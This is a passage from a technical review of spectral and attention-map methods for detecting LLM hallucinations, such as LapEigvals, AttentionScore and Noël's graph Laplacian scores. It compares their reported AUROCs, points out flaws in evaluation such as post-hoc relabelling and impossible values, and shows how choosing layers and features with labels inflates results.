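Binkowski and colleagues varied one setting of the method at a time on TriviaQA to measure its effect. Using more eigenvalues per head generally helped, but LapEigvals with only the five largest from each head beat AttnEigvals with 100. Going from 50 to 100 raised LapEigvals' AUROC with Llama-3.1-8B from 0.888 to 0.889.

AttnEigvals depended more on *k*, probably in part because tokens from the main prompt's fixed examples fill the top places in each head's list. A short list would then contain little that varies between answers.

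The choice of layers made a larger difference. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.1, LapEigvals reached an AUROC of 0.780 on TriviaQA using the best single layer and 0.872 using all 32 layers. The best layer also changed with the dataset. At a temperature of 1.0, it was layer 14 for HaluEval and layer 31, the last one, for NQ-Open. Anyone using a single layer would need labelled answers from each new source to find the best one.

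*Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar comparison for another detector, with a mean AUROC of 0.751 for the middle layer alone and 0.798 for all layers. Unlike the directed Laplacian, this detector's Laplacian needs a full eigendecomposition. Combining layers seems to help with more than one kind of Laplacian.

For LapEigvals, the per-layer results also complicate the claim that the Laplacian is the crucial step. Averaged over the six datasets, the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.1 were:

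| Probe | Best single layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| AttnEigvals | 0.761 | 0.799 |
| LapEigvals | 0.756 | 0.829 |

The directed Laplacian outperforms plain self-attention only when the probe combines layers. Binkowski and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread over many layers. This fits the right-hand column but doesn't explain why the Laplacian features gain almost twice as much from combining layers as plain self-attention does. One untested explanation is that received attention depends heavily on things unrelated to correctness, such as the wording of the question. With many layers, a probe can cancel such an influence by giving opposite weights to heads that share it.

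### Sampling temperature

For the temperature experiment, Binkowski and colleagues drew 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 correct TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, trained the probes on them, and repeated this ten times at each temperature. LapEigvals performed best at every temperature. This is better evidence for its lead on TriviaQA than the main table, because the classes were the same size and the repeated runs show how much the results vary.

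All three probes improved as the temperature rose. On the full TriviaQA data, LapEigvals scored 0.872 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.889 at 1.0. One plausible reason is that the mistakes differ. At 1.0, a model can answer wrongly by sampling an unlikely token, even if its most probable answer was correct. At 0.1, most wrong answers are the model's most probable ones, which may be harder to tell from correct answers. The 0.1 result is the better guide for question-answering systems run at low temperature.

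The improvement is not universal, although the paper reports it as consistent. On NQ-Open with Llama-3.2-3B, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered LapEigvals from 0.779 to 0.693, AttnEigvals from 0.772 to 0.694 and AttnLogDet from 0.763 to 0.690. At the higher temperature, LapEigvals was therefore slightly behind AttnEigvals. All three fell by similar amounts, so the drop probably comes from the answers or their labels rather than any one set of features.

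### Four prompts

Besides the main prompt, which had five examples, Binkowski and colleagues tried one prompt with a single example and two with none, again with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. They limited *k* to 50 because some of the texts were now shorter than 100 tokens. The last column of the table below gives the standard deviation of the four AUROCs in each row.

| Probe | Five examples | One example | No examples, longer instruction | No examples, shorter instruction | Standard deviation |
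|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLogDet | 0.842 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.007 |
| AttnEigvals | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 | 0.016 |
| LapEigvals | 0.888 | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.005 |

The paper's text gives different standard deviations: 0.016 for AttnLogDet, 0.07 for AttnEigvals and 0.05 for LapEigvals. It seems to swap the first two and omit a zero from two of the three. The conclusion that LapEigvals varies least from prompt to prompt still holds.

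More importantly, LapEigvals leads AttnEigvals by 0.046 with five examples in the prompt and 0.042 with one, but by only 0.020 with either of the prompts that have none. LapEigvals' own score barely changes, so the lead shrinks almost entirely because AttnEigvals does better without examples.

This fits the suspicion that the fixed example tokens waste many of AttnEigvals' features. AttnLogDet should be less sensitive to them, because a fixed token adds the same constant to every log-determinant, which need not affect a probe. Its AUROC did vary less than AttnEigvals' did. More than half of the lead on TriviaQA may therefore come from the choice of prompt. The remaining 0.020 is only about 1.6 standard errors under the same cautious assumption of separate test answers, though it appears with both prompts.

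### Transfer between datasets

A probe is more useful if it also works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Binkowski and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other five, using Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.0. LapEigvals had these AUROCs, with tests on the training dataset's own held-out answers in bold:

| Training dataset | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
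|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | **0.830** | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.629 |
| HaluEval | 0.685 | **0.873** | 0.796 | 0.778 | 0.848 | 0.595 |
| NQ-Open | 0.656 | 0.792 | **0.827** | 0.748 | 0.843 | 0.564 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.673 | 0.801 | 0.806 | **0.791** | 0.841 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.773 | **0.889** | 0.522 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.552 | 0.529 | 0.569 | 0.631 | **0.829** |

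Transfer among HaluEval, NQ-Open, SQuADv2 and TriviaQA works well. A LapEigvals probe trained on HaluEval scores 0.848 on TriviaQA, slightly more than an AttnEigvals probe trained on TriviaQA. Transfer to CoQA is much worse, with probes trained on these four datasets scoring between 0.656 and 0.702. CoQA's questions are conversational, and Binkowski and his co-authors included it to test longer inputs, so the text may differ too much in both style and length for the probes.

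LapEigvals beats the other two probes on all 20 pairs of different training and test datasets that exclude TruthfulQA. Its average over these pairs is 0.772, compared with 0.707 for AttnEigvals and 0.694 for AttnLogDet. Its lead over AttnEigvals is 0.065, larger than the 0.042 on the same five datasets without transfer. This is the paper's best argument for the directed Laplacian, because a probe that had learned only the peculiarities of one dataset should lose its advantage on another. However, the evidence comes from a single model with the main prompt, which puts AttnEigvals at a disadvantage.

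TruthfulQA is the one dataset where LapEigvals probes clearly fail to transfer. Probes trained on the other datasets score between 0.522 and 0.629 on it, and a probe trained on it does almost as badly on the others. In eight of these ten pairs of training and test datasets, at least one of the simpler probes does better. For example, AttnEigvals trained on SQuADv2 scores 0.711 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.625 for LapEigvals.

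A small training set could explain why a probe trained on TruthfulQA doesn't work elsewhere, but not why probes trained on thousands of answers fail on TruthfulQA. They may fail because TruthfulQA's wrong answers are more often misconceptions than guesses. The probes may also partly be recognising difficult questions. The attention maps include the question, so a probe could learn which types of question in its training dataset usually get wrong answers, and this would not carry over to TruthfulQA. Training a probe on the attention maps of the questions alone would show how much of the 0.829 depends on the answers.

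The paper mainly reports transfer as a percentage drop from the result without transfer, and LapEigvals had the smallest drop in nearly half of the cases. Percentage drops can mislead because the AUROC of a probe that starts near chance has little room to fall. Absolute AUROCs are better for choosing a detector, and they show strong results among the four similar datasets but near-chance results on TruthfulQA.

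### Practical limits

A probe with *k* = 100 eigenvalues per head can't score a text of fewer than 100 tokens. This restriction is mild because five eigenvalues per head worked well on TriviaQA, but a smaller *k* has to be chosen before training.

The need for attention weights is a harder limit. It rules out closed models for outsiders, and even with an open model, a user may have to switch to a slower implementation of attention because common fast ones never store the full map. The maps also grow with the square of the text length. For a text of 2,000 tokens, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B produce about 2 billion non-zero weights. However, computing the eigenvalues of the directed Laplacian requires only the column sums and the diagonal of each map, so software can process one layer at a time and discard its maps afterward.

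Each probe also works only with the model it was trained on. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which applies a statistical distance between distributions to hallucination detection, uses the LapEigvals feature vector without the PCA step. With or without PCA, a model with a different number of layers or heads produces a vector of a different length, so the old weights no longer fit. Matching numbers would not solve the problem, because there is no reason to expect the fifth head of layer 10 to do the same job in Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5, even though both have 32 layers of 32 heads. A new model therefore needs a new set of labeled answers, and Binkowski and colleagues warn that labels from a judge model can add noise. They tested their probes only on English text.

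## October 2025 to February 2026: connectivity scores without a trained classifier

In *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Noël (2025) tried replacing the trained probe with a simpler detector that computes one number from one layer and compares it with a threshold. Two more papers followed, one on mathematical proofs in January 2026 and one on tool calls in February. All three papers use the symmetrised Laplacian, whereas LapEigvals uses the directed one.

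### From attention maps to signals on a graph

After symmetrising the attention maps, Noël combines the heads of each layer into one graph. The formula weights each head by its total attention, which is the same for every head because each row of a map sums to 1, so the result is a plain average. Llama-3.1-8B therefore produces 32 graphs instead of 1,024. This greatly reduces computation, but averaging can hide a change in a few heads.

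The next step is to decompose the symmetrised Laplacian *L* = *D* − *W* of each layer into eigenvalues 0 = λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ … ≤ λ_T, where *T* is the number of tokens, and their eigenvectors. The larger the eigenvalue, the more its eigenvector varies between strongly linked tokens, so researchers in graph signal processing treat the eigenvalues as frequencies. Dahlem and colleagues point out that an attention map and its transpose have the same eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues can't show which way the attention flows.

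The hidden states now come in as signals on this graph. Each token *i* has a hidden state *x*ᵢ, a vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Any one position in these vectors gives every token a number, and projecting those numbers onto the eigenvectors shows how much of their variation is slow and how much is fast. Let *s*ₘ be the squared size of the projection onto eigenvector *m*, summed over all positions, and let *p*ₘ be its share of the total. Noël computes five statistics per layer:

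- The Fiedler value is λ₂.
- The Dirichlet energy is *E* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² over all pairs of tokens, which equals Σ λₘ*s*ₘ. It is low when strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states.
- Smoothness is 1 − *E* / (λ_T Σ *s*ₘ). The denominator is the highest energy that hidden states of the same total size could have.
- The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the sum of *p*ₘ over the upper half of the frequencies.
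- Spectral entropy is −Σ *p*ₘ log *p*ₘ. It is low when a few frequencies hold most of the energy.

Only the Fiedler value is computed from attention alone. The other four scores also use the hidden states, so a good result for one of them doesn't show that the attention graph itself carries the information. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026), which uses similar tools to study in-context learning, also distinguishes Noël's combination of attention and hidden states from detectors that rely on attention spectra.

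The four-token map from the first section shows how these statistics can disagree. Suppose each token's hidden state is a single number:

| Hidden states of tokens 1 to 4 | Fiedler value | Dirichlet energy | Smoothness | HFER | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.464 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.464 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 1.06 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.464 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

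The first row is the smoothest because its values follow the weak split between {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The third row has less energy than the second but a higher HFER because nearly all its variation falls on the third eigenvalue, 0.787, which counts fully as "high frequency" even though it is well below the largest, 1.149. This concentration also gives the third row the lowest entropy. Low entropy means that a signal's energy is concentrated on a few eigenvalues, which can happen even when the signal isn't smooth.

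Scale matters too. Doubling every hidden state quadruples the Dirichlet energy and leaves the other statistics unchanged.

The causal mask limits how high the Fiedler value can go. The last token receives no attention from later tokens, so its degree in the averaged graph is at most 0.5. The Fiedler value can't exceed any token's degree by more than a factor of *T*/(*T* − 1), which gives

$$\lambda_2 \le \frac{T}{2(T-1)}.$$

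The Fiedler value can be at most 0.75 for three tokens and about 0.505 for 100. It is exactly 0.5 when each token gives equal weight to every token it can attend to.

### October 2025: true and false statements

Noël first compared how three small models, DistilGPT-2, GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, process true and false text. The false statements included "Two plus two equals seven" and "Five is smaller than three". The models read these statements rather than generating them, so the experiment tests whether a model's internals react to a false sentence, not whether they reveal its own mistakes.

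In three runs per model on true statements, the Dirichlet energy rose from about 10,000 in the first layer to a peak of 2 to 9 million and then fell to about 100,000. Noël calls this the "energy mountain" and treats it as a sign of reliable processing. Energy grows with the square of the hidden states' size, so larger hidden states in the middle layers could produce the same curve. Smoothness or HFER would be a better basis for the claim.

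Logical contradictions raised the final-layer HFER from 0.12 to 0.20 in DistilGPT-2, from 0.14 to 0.22 in GPT-2 and from 0.13 to 0.21 in GPT-2 Medium. These effects are large, at 1.05 to 1.20 standard deviations, but the plots show only three runs per condition, and a t-test on effects of this size with so few runs would give a p-value above 0.1. Replacing one entity with another had a smaller effect, raising the final entropy by 0.03 in each model.

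Semantic errors, such as false but coherent claims, hardly changed HFER or entropy in these models, but they slightly raised the final-layer Fiedler value, for example from 0.77 to 0.81 in GPT-2. Noël suggests that the model forces too much coherence onto a false statement. In three newer models, the Fiedler value fell instead, from 0.66 to 0.63 in Phi-3-mini, from 0.76 to 0.73 in Llama-3.2-1B, and from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B, where the standard deviation was 0.31.

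Many of these Fiedler values are higher than the paper's definition allows. With a causal mask, that definition gives at most 0.75 for any text of three or more tokens, but the true statements averaged between 0.76 and 0.78 in the GPT-2 models. A normalised Laplacian could produce such values. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025), a companion paper, reports checks with both a normalised Laplacian and the ordinary symmetrised version. The comparison between true and false statements may still hold, but it's unclear which matrix the values were computed from.

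The detector itself flags a statement when its final-layer Fiedler value is unusually high compared with those of true statements, using a separate threshold for each subject area. Noël tested it on 80 samples, of which 50 were factual and 30 were hallucinations:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | 88.75% | 71 |
| Perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model | 75% | 60 |
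| A version of SelfCheckGPT, which compares several samples | 65% | 52 |
| Calling everything factual | 62.5% | 50 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed hallucinations from false alarms. If all nine errors were missed hallucinations, the detector caught 70% of hallucinations with no false alarms, whereas if all nine were false alarms, it caught every hallucination but wrongly flagged 18% of the factual samples. The rule flags only high Fiedler values, so it would tend to miss semantic errors in the three newer models, where the value fell.

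### January 2026: valid and invalid proofs

*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) used a larger dataset and reported much larger effects. The data were 454 theorem-proof pairs from MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems written for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and language models generated the 300 invalid ones. Noël then ran all the proofs through seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

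The strongest statistic differed between models. In the table below, the effect size is the absolute value of Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two means in standard deviations. The last column gives the number of proofs that Noël relabelled from invalid to valid.

| Model | Statistic and layer | Mean, valid | Mean, invalid | Effect size | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Fiedler value, 0 | 0.536 | 0.412 | 3.02 | 51 |
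| Llama-3.2-3B | HFER, 11 | 0.106 | 0.187 | 2.97 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HFER, 30 | 0.170 | 0.333 | 3.00 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Entropy, 0 | 3.317 | 2.401 | 2.93 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HFER, 26 | 0.236 | 0.405 | 2.43 | 33 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness, 25 | 0.438 | 0.076 | 3.30 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | Smoothness, 26 | 0.639 | 0.354 | 2.09 | 36 |

If the values followed two bell curves of equal width, these effect sizes would correspond to AUROCs between about 0.93 and 0.99. Accuracy with a single threshold ranged from 85.9% to 94.9%, compared with about 57% for calling every proof invalid. Accuracy fell to between 82.8% and 85.9% when the layers and thresholds were chosen on separate data.

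The relabelling makes these results hard to interpret. Lean can reject a correct proof because it runs out of time or lacks a library. For example, it timed out on a correct one-line proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Noël looked for such cases among proofs that the spectral method classified as valid but Lean had rejected, found these proofs "overwhelmingly mathematically correct", and changed their labels.

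Every such correction turns a detector error into a success. The number of corrections also depends on which model processes the proofs, although a proof's validity does not. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 41 relabelled proofs are 9% of the data, so 94.9% accuracy on the new labels would be about 86% on the original ones at the same threshold. A fair correction would have people check all 300 rejected proofs without seeing the proofs' scores.

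Authorship is a second problem, because people wrote most of the valid proofs and models wrote all of the invalid ones. Noël addressed this by comparing 16 relabelled proofs with 16 invalid ones, all generated by models. The final-layer Fiedler value still differed significantly, with an effect size of 1.30, but no other spectral statistic did. But the 16 relabelled proofs were in the valid group only because the spectral method had scored them as valid, so some difference in spectral scores would appear even if the scores had nothing to do with logic.

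In a better test, Noël made 40 damaged variants of the human proofs by deleting steps or inserting incorrect lemmas. The final-layer HFER of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.331 to 0.378, an effect size of 1.10, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78. This is the paper's best evidence that the scores depend on something beyond authorship. A comparison group of harmless edits would make it stronger, since any edit may disturb a polished text, and deleting steps also shortens it. Accuracy stayed between 87% and 100% across five groups of proofs sorted by length, but Dahlem and colleagues found that controlling for length lowered the AUROC of other spectral scores by as much as 0.28.

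Noël also asked whether the Laplacian is needed. On Llama-3.1-8B, three simple statistics of the attention weights had effect sizes of 1.36 (entropy), 1.53 (inequality of the weights) and 1.76 (largest weight), compared with 3.00 for HFER. The comparison favours HFER because it also uses the hidden states and comes from the best layer, while the attention entropy is averaged over all heads and layers. A fair baseline would take a simple hidden-state statistic from its own best layer.

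The effect was much weaker outside formal proofs. On 227 natural-language solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, of which 53 were valid, the best statistic for Llama-3.2-1B was the Fiedler value of layer 14, with an effect size of 0.78. A single threshold on this value classified 175 solutions correctly (77.1%), one more than calling every solution invalid would. On a balanced subset of 98 solutions, the Fiedler value reached 68.4% accuracy. A logistic regression and a random forest trained on the spectral features were less accurate on the full set, at 69.6% and 74.5%, so with so few examples a single threshold did at least as well as a trained classifier.

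To look for a cause, Noël set the queries of induction heads to zero in Llama-3.1-8B, disabling these heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text. The Fiedler value rose in layers 4 to 10. Noël describes this as a loss of connectivity, but a higher Fiedler value means a better connected graph. Setting the queries to zero can itself explain the rise, because it makes every raw score 0. Softmax then spreads the head's attention evenly, and even attention has a Fiedler value close to the maximum. The experiment shows how disabling heads changes the graph but provides little evidence about reasoning.

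Some of the published values are again impossible under the stated formulas. Smoothness must lie between 0 and 1, because the energy can't be negative or exceed its maximum, but the reported means for invalid proofs include −0.144 in layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini and 1.005 in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. The Fiedler value of 0.536 reported for valid proofs in Llama-3.2-1B exceeds the maximum possible for any text longer than 15 tokens. A normalised Laplacian could explain the Fiedler value but not the smoothness values, because smoothness stays between 0 and 1 for either matrix. The smoothness results in particular deserve caution until someone reproduces these numbers from the definitions.

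### February 2026: tool calls

In February 2026, Noël applied the method to software agents' calls to outside tools, using 1,000 general-domain calls for each model from the public dataset Glaive Function Calling v2. Qwen 2.5 0.5B got 20.0% of them wrong, Mistral 7B 20.7% and Llama 3.1 8B 21.7%. On another 1,000 calls, these about finance, Llama got 61.3% wrong. Noël set the thresholds on 50 to 100 labelled calls.

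The main results are for recall, the share of wrong calls that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct calls that the detector flags. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Model and domain | Score | Calls that were wrong | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | Smoothness, layer 26 | 21.7% | 98.2% (213 of 217) | 23.6% | 88% |
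| Llama 3.1 8B, general | Five features, for high recall | 21.7% | 97.7% (212 of 217) | 34.0% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | Five features, for high precision | 21.7% | 10.1% (22 of 217) | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finance | Entropy, layer 27 | 61.3% | 95.8% (587 of 613) | 64.4% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finance | Three features | 61.3% | 86.1% (528 of 613) | 81.0% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B, general | Entropy, layer 3 | 20.7% | 94.7% (196 of 207) | 22.0% | 88% |
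| Mistral 7B, general | Five features, for high AUROC | 20.7% | 82.1% (170 of 207) | 60.5% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, general | Smoothness, layer 7 | 20.0% | 78.0% (156 of 200) | 40.0% | 29% |

A detector that flags every call has a recall of 100%, so recall is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. The smoothness score from Llama's layer 26 catches 213 of the 217 errors, but it also flags about 690 of the 783 correct calls, a false-alarm rate of 88%. Flagging the same number of calls at random, about 903 of the 1,000, would catch about 196 errors, so the score catches only about 17 more than chance. Noël calls such single-layer scores "near-perfect hallucination detectors", but the false-alarm rate contradicts that description.

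The five-feature version is much better at almost the same recall, letting through about 376 calls, of which only 5 are wrong. A system that sends flagged calls to a slower check could skip more than a third of the checks with it.

The detector's precision on finance calls is 81.0% in large part because Llama gets 61.3% of those calls wrong, so flagging every call would give 61.3% precision. In the general domain, where 21.7% of calls are wrong, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 43%. Precision is therefore not comparable between domains with different error rates, although the paper presents this configuration as the best balance of recall and precision.

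AUROC avoids both problems. The best combinations of features reached 0.900 for Mistral, 0.875 for Qwen and 0.845 for Llama in the general domain, and 0.817 for Llama on finance. By this measure, Llama's errors were the hardest of the three to detect, which undermines the paper's "Loud Liar" idea that larger models fail more obviously and that Llama's failures are the easiest to spot. The paper bases this idea on the recall of 98.2%.

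Single statistics performed worse, even at their best layer. Smoothness had AUROCs of 0.761 for Llama, 0.804 for Mistral and 0.812 for Qwen. Perplexity, which needs neither attention maps nor a choice of layer, had 0.71, 0.79 and 0.28. Reversing the sign for Qwen turns its 0.28 into 0.72, and the direction of the spectral scores was also chosen. After this reversal, a single spectral statistic clearly beats perplexity only on Qwen, by about 0.09, and is practically tied with it on Mistral.

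Higher sampling temperatures mostly made detection harder. For Qwen, smoothness's AUROC fell from 0.812 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.667 at 1.5, while the Fiedler value's rose from 0.657 to 0.747. LapEigvals mostly improved with temperature on question answering, so neither result is likely to be a general rule.

### Which way each signal points

A score that needs no training is most useful if a higher value indicates the same thing in every model. *Geometry of Reason* claims this consistency across architectures, but its detailed results support the claim only for HFER.

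HFER is the most consistent of the five. It was higher for invalid proofs in every model where it was among the ten strongest statistics, and logical contradictions also raised it in the three GPT-2 models.

The Fiedler value was lower for invalid proofs, for wrong MATH solutions and, according to Noël, for wrong tool calls. In the October paper, semantic errors also lowered it in the three newer models but raised it in the three GPT-2 models. Noël interpreted the GPT-2 results as a sign that errors come with too much connectivity.

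The direction of the entropy difference changes between tasks and even between nearby layers. False statements and wrong tool calls had higher entropy than correct ones, which Noël attributes to attention dissolving into noise. For proofs, however, Noël reports higher entropy in valid ones. Even this varied by layer in Llama-3.2-3B, where valid proofs had lower entropy than invalid ones in layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) but higher entropy in layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44). An explanation based on order and disorder would have to account for this reversal within two layers.

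The direction of the difference in smoothness isn't consistent either. Smoothness was lower for wrong tool calls in Qwen and for invalid proofs in the late layers of Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B, but it was higher for invalid proofs in layers 8 to 13 of Llama-3.1-8B. The name can also be confusing, because the October paper's "smoothness index", *E* / Σ *s*ₘ, is high for rough signals.

Whether invalid proofs have higher or lower Dirichlet energy than valid ones depends on the model. In layer 26 of Phi-3.5-mini, invalid proofs had about half the energy of valid ones, while in layer 19 of Qwen2.5-0.5B they had 12% more. Anyone applying any of these scores, except perhaps HFER, to a new model therefore needs labelled examples to find out which values are suspicious.

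### The cost of a full decomposition

Because the directed Laplacian is triangular, computing its eigenvalues mostly requires summing the columns of each attention map. For Llama-3.1-8B and a 500-token text, that involves about 128 million attention weights. AttentionScore uses about half a million if it covers every layer.

The symmetrised Laplacian isn't triangular, and the number of steps in a full decomposition grows as *T*³. At 500 tokens that is 125 million steps per layer, or 4 billion for 32 layers, multiplied by a constant that depends on the algorithm. At 2,000 tokens, the decompositions take at least 100 times as many steps as the column sums. Averaging the heads first keeps the computation manageable, since decomposing every head separately would take 32 times as many steps.

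Not every statistic needs the full decomposition. The Dirichlet energy follows directly from the weights and hidden states. Smoothness also needs the largest eigenvalue, and the Fiedler value is the second-smallest. Iterative methods can find either eigenvalue in roughly *T*² steps per iteration. HFER requires half of the eigenvectors, and spectral entropy requires all of them. The most consistent signal is therefore one of those that require the most computation.

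Reported running times vary widely. Noël reports 10 to 60 seconds for texts of up to 512 tokens and calls this practical for real-time use, although most users would not wait that long for a check on one answer. In the tool-call experiments, the overhead was less than 5% of the model's own running time for texts under 200 tokens, and 1,000 calls took 15 to 30 minutes in total on one A100 graphics processor. Running time grows with the cube of text length, so it increases about 17-fold between 200 and 512 tokens. That is not enough to explain the difference between the two reports, so the implementations probably differ.

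## How much of the accuracy comes from labels

Many detectors fall between a fixed formula, which uses no labelled answers, and a trained probe, which uses thousands. The table orders the methods covered so far by how much of each is fitted to labels.

| What labels decide | Method |
|---|---|
| Nothing | AttentionScore over all layers, as Binkowski and colleagues computed it in 2025 |
| The sign | The features of Dahlem and colleagues |
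| The layer | AttentionScore in LLM-Check, where Sriramanan and colleagues give the best of 32 layers |
| The layer and the threshold | The self-attention recipe in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations* |
| The statistic, layer, sign and threshold | Noël's scores, which use the symmetrised Laplacian |
| A weight for every feature | AttnLogDet, AttnEigvals and LapEigvals, the last of which uses the directed Laplacian |

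Labels can matter a lot even if they are used only to choose a score's sign, which determines whether high or low values indicate a hallucination. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.28 on Qwen's tool calls, so reversing its sign raises the AUROC by 0.44 to 0.72. For a score with a true AUROC of 0.72, about 20 labelled answers, half of them wrong, would identify the correct sign about 95% of the time. A score with a true AUROC of 0.55 would need about 360 labelled answers for the same reliability. The correct sign may also hold for only one dataset, as Dahlem and colleagues found.

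AUROC needs no threshold, so comparisons based on it don't count the labels needed to set one. A trained probe may also need labels to set its threshold.

### The same log-determinants with and without training

AttentionScore and AttnLogDet start from the same numbers, the log-determinants of the attention maps, so comparing them isolates the effect of training. Binkowski and colleagues also tried both on single layers, which splits the difference into smaller steps. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA:

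| Version | Log-determinants with their own weight | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore, all layers | 0 | 0.511 | 0.532 |
| AttentionScore, best layer | 0 | 0.571 | 0.602 |
| AttnLogDet, best layer | 32 | 0.741 | 0.754 |
| AttnLogDet, all layers | 1,024 | 0.827 | 0.842 |

At a temperature of 1.0, choosing a layer adds 0.070, giving each head in one layer its own weight adds 0.152, and including the other layers adds 0.088. The largest gain comes from only 32 weights, which supports the idea that some heads' scores rise with hallucination while others' fall, so they cancel when AttentionScore adds them up.

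Overfitting doesn't explain that gain. At a temperature of 0.1, the single-layer probe scored 0.739 on its training answers and 0.741 on the test answers. The all-layer probe overfit somewhat, scoring 0.861 on the training answers and 0.827 on the test answers.

By this comparison, labels account for nearly all of AttnLogDet's advantage over chance. But the comparison depends on how well the untrained score is implemented, and the same group later got a very different result for that score.

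### Why AttentionScore improved in 2026

In their 2026 paper on attention sinks, Binkowski and colleagues give AttentionScore an AUROC of 0.678 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, and AttnLogDet 0.827. They generated the answers at a temperature of 0.1, so the fair comparison is with the 2025 results at that temperature. AttnLogDet had exactly the same AUROC then, while AttentionScore had only 0.511. The other shared datasets show a similar pattern:

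| Dataset | AttentionScore, 2025 | AttentionScore, 2026 | AttnLogDet, 2025 | AttnLogDet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.587 | 0.770 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| NQ-Open | 0.558 | 0.677 | 0.768 | 0.759 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.521 | 0.656 | 0.758 | 0.752 |
| TriviaQA | 0.511 | 0.678 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.537 | 0.704 | 0.820 | 0.765 |

On average, the untrained score rose by 0.154 and the trained probe fell by 0.012. The 2026 paper does not explain the change, but the two papers' methods differ in several ways.

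The most likely cause is length. The 2026 formula divides the sum of the log self-attention weights by the number of tokens, whereas the 2025 paper mentions summing over heads but not dividing by length. Without that division, a difference in length can easily outweigh every other difference between two texts. If two 100-token texts differ by 0.43 per token, as the two *Big Al* titles do, their sums differ by 43. At about −5.6 per token, eight extra tokens would cancel that difference.

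A missing division would also explain why AttnLogDet barely changed. Length shifts the log-determinants of all heads in the same direction, so a probe can remove much of the effect by subtracting some heads' values from others'. AttentionScore cannot do this because it only adds the values together.

A different sign can't be the whole explanation, because reversing it would only change an AUROC of 0.511 to 0.489. The sign may still have changed along with the formula. Binkowski and colleagues wrote in 2026 that LLM-Check found lower scores for hallucinated text, but LLM-Check reported higher ones. Choosing a better layer isn't enough either, since the best single layer reached only 0.571 in 2025.

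The prompt also changed, from one with five fixed examples in 2025 to one from another research group, and so did the labels, with gpt-4.1 replacing gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Either change could have improved AttentionScore's results, for instance if answer length predicted correctness better under the new prompt. Recomputing the 2025 scores with and without the division would show how much of the rise comes from the formula.

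The estimated benefit of training shrinks from 0.26 to 0.09 on these five datasets. The 2026 figure of 0.09 is probably the better estimate, because the baseline behind the 0.26 was near chance and may have been a poor version of the score. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset in the 2026 paper, AttnLogDet beats AttentionScore by 0.04 to 0.15. Replacing AttnLogDet's log-determinants with the largest eigenvalues of the directed Laplacian adds another 0.01 on average. Training therefore matters much more than the Laplacian in these experiments, even with the stronger baseline.

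### How high the best of many useless scores can get

Choosing a layer with labels looks harmless next to fitting thousands of weights, but it can produce impressive results from noise. Take a score that carries no information. On *n*₁ hallucinated and *n*₀ correct answers, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}.$$

For 300 answers, 60 of them hallucinated, the AUROC of an uninformative feature has a standard deviation of 0.042. Four statistics in each of 32 layers make 128 layer-feature pairs. If the pairs are independent and uninformative, and we can choose each pair's sign, the best one has an average AUROC about 2.8 standard deviations above 0.5, or about 0.5 + 2.8 × 0.042 = 0.62.

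Combining features makes this worse. Suppose we take the five best useless pairs, orient each one so that it seems to work, and add them up on the same scale. The table gives the approximate AUROCs when 20% of the answers are hallucinated and we measure performance on the answers we used for the choice:

| Labelled answers | Best single pair | Sum of the best five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
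| 100 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 300 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

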